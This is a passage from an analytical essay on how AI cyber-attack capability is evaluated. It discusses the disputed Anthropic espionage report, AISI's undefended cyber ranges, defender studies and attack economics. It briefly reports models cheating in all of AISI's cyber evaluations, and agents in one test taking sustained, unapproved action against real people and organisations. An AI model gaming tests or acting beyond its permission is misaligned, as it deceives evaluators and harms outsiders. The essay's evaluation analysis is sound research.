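Security researchers doubted parts of the account. Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that other defenders would need to look for the same intruders or check the story. He also thought the attackers had done nothing new, since they relied on widely available tools. Dan Tentler, who runs the security company Phobos Group, told the news site Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Anthropic also corrected its description of the attack's speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in total, often several per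 second.

The 80 to 90% figure deserves particular caution because Anthropic did not explain how it measured the work. If the figure is a share of commands, a model could issue nearly all of them while people made every important decision. Anthropic also sells the model, and a report of its abilities may be good publicity as well as a warning. But the company was also admitting that criminals or spies had misused its product, and it reported failures that made the model look less impressive.

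Even on a sceptical reading, the campaign shows a weakness in counting only full completions. Claude Opus 4.5, released the same month as Anthropic's report, got only about a third of the way through The Last Ones by itself. A developer that required a complete unaided attack before tightening its safeguards would have had no reason to act. Yet models of that period, with people making a few of the decisions, seem to have helped spies get into real organisations. The number of steps completed is a better guide to this kind of help than the number of completions, but it still does not show how far a model and a person would get together. To find out, the institute could let a person with limited skills make four to six decisions in each run and compare the results with those of the model alone.

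### What a completed range leaves open

The most important limitation of the ranges is that they have no defenders. AISI says its results therefore do not show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage on a live network. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) gives some idea of how much defenders matter by testing AI attackers against AI defenders on several simulated networks. Without a defender, the attackers succeeded between 41% and 100% of the time. When Claude Opus 4.6 defended a simulated military network of 15 machines, it contained the attack completely in 48 minutes. On a company network, it tripled the time the attacker needed and cut the number of compromised machines by 45%.

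These results come from a few networks and from weaker models than Astra, so they do not show that a defender would stop the newest attackers. They do show that the completion rate depends on the defender as well as the attacker. A threshold based on an undefended range will be too strict for a company with a good security team, but about right for the many small organisations that have none.

Zero Energy is also smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users, which gives an attacker fewer ways in but less to search. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), by other researchers, presents an open collection of several ranges. Six AI systems received the same instructions and step limit, and completed a substantial share of the tasks, some of which involved moving from a first foothold to other machines. Testing on several networks makes it easier to tell general ability from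 luck with one design, but publishing the tests makes it more likely that future models will be trained on them.

A recorded success may also result from cheating. In July, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability. A model that reaches the end of a range through a fault in the test has shown some ingenuity, but not necessarily the ability the testers wanted to measure. Someone has to read the record of the run to find out whether this happened. In a routine AISI cyber test, AI agents also took sustained, unapproved action against real people and organisations. A simulated network protects outsiders only if the model cannot leave it. AISI tested Zero Energy without internet access, which reduced this danger but also deprived the models of resources that a real attacker would have.

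Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that measuring what a model can do is not enough to estimate risk, an objection that more realistic ranges would not answer. An analyst also has to study whether attackers would adopt the model and how much harm they could do with it. In their case study, models used as cybersecurity assistants usually complied with requests but were only moderately accurate. Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk moderate because the models gave attackers little practical advantage and limited potential for harm.

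The technical part of that judgment is out of date. Models in early 2025 helped with moderate accuracy, but newer ones can take over a hardened network unaided. The Anthropic case is also evidence, though disputed, that at least one capable group was willing to use AI for much of its work. But the wider argument still applies to the Zero Energy result, which does not show how many attackers would use such a model or what they would gain.

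Lukošiūtė and Swanda want evaluations to include economic measures, and AISI's cost figures are a start. How much those figures matter depends on what else an attacker has to pay for. A criminal group might spend $5,000 on getting into a company, $10,000 on taking over its network and $20,000 on collecting and hiding the money. If a model took over the network for $168, the total would fall from $35,000 to about $25,000, a saving of 28%. That would make more attacks worthwhile, but far fewer than if the cost of the whole attack had fallen by the same proportion as the cost of taking over the network. A spy agency would have no money to collect or hide, so the same model would cut its costs by about two-thirds, from $15,000 to about $5,000.

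AISI calls the Astra results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models may be capable of more than they showed. The same may be true of GPT-5.6 Sol, so its failures on Zero Energy are much weaker evidence of safety than Astra's successes are of danger.
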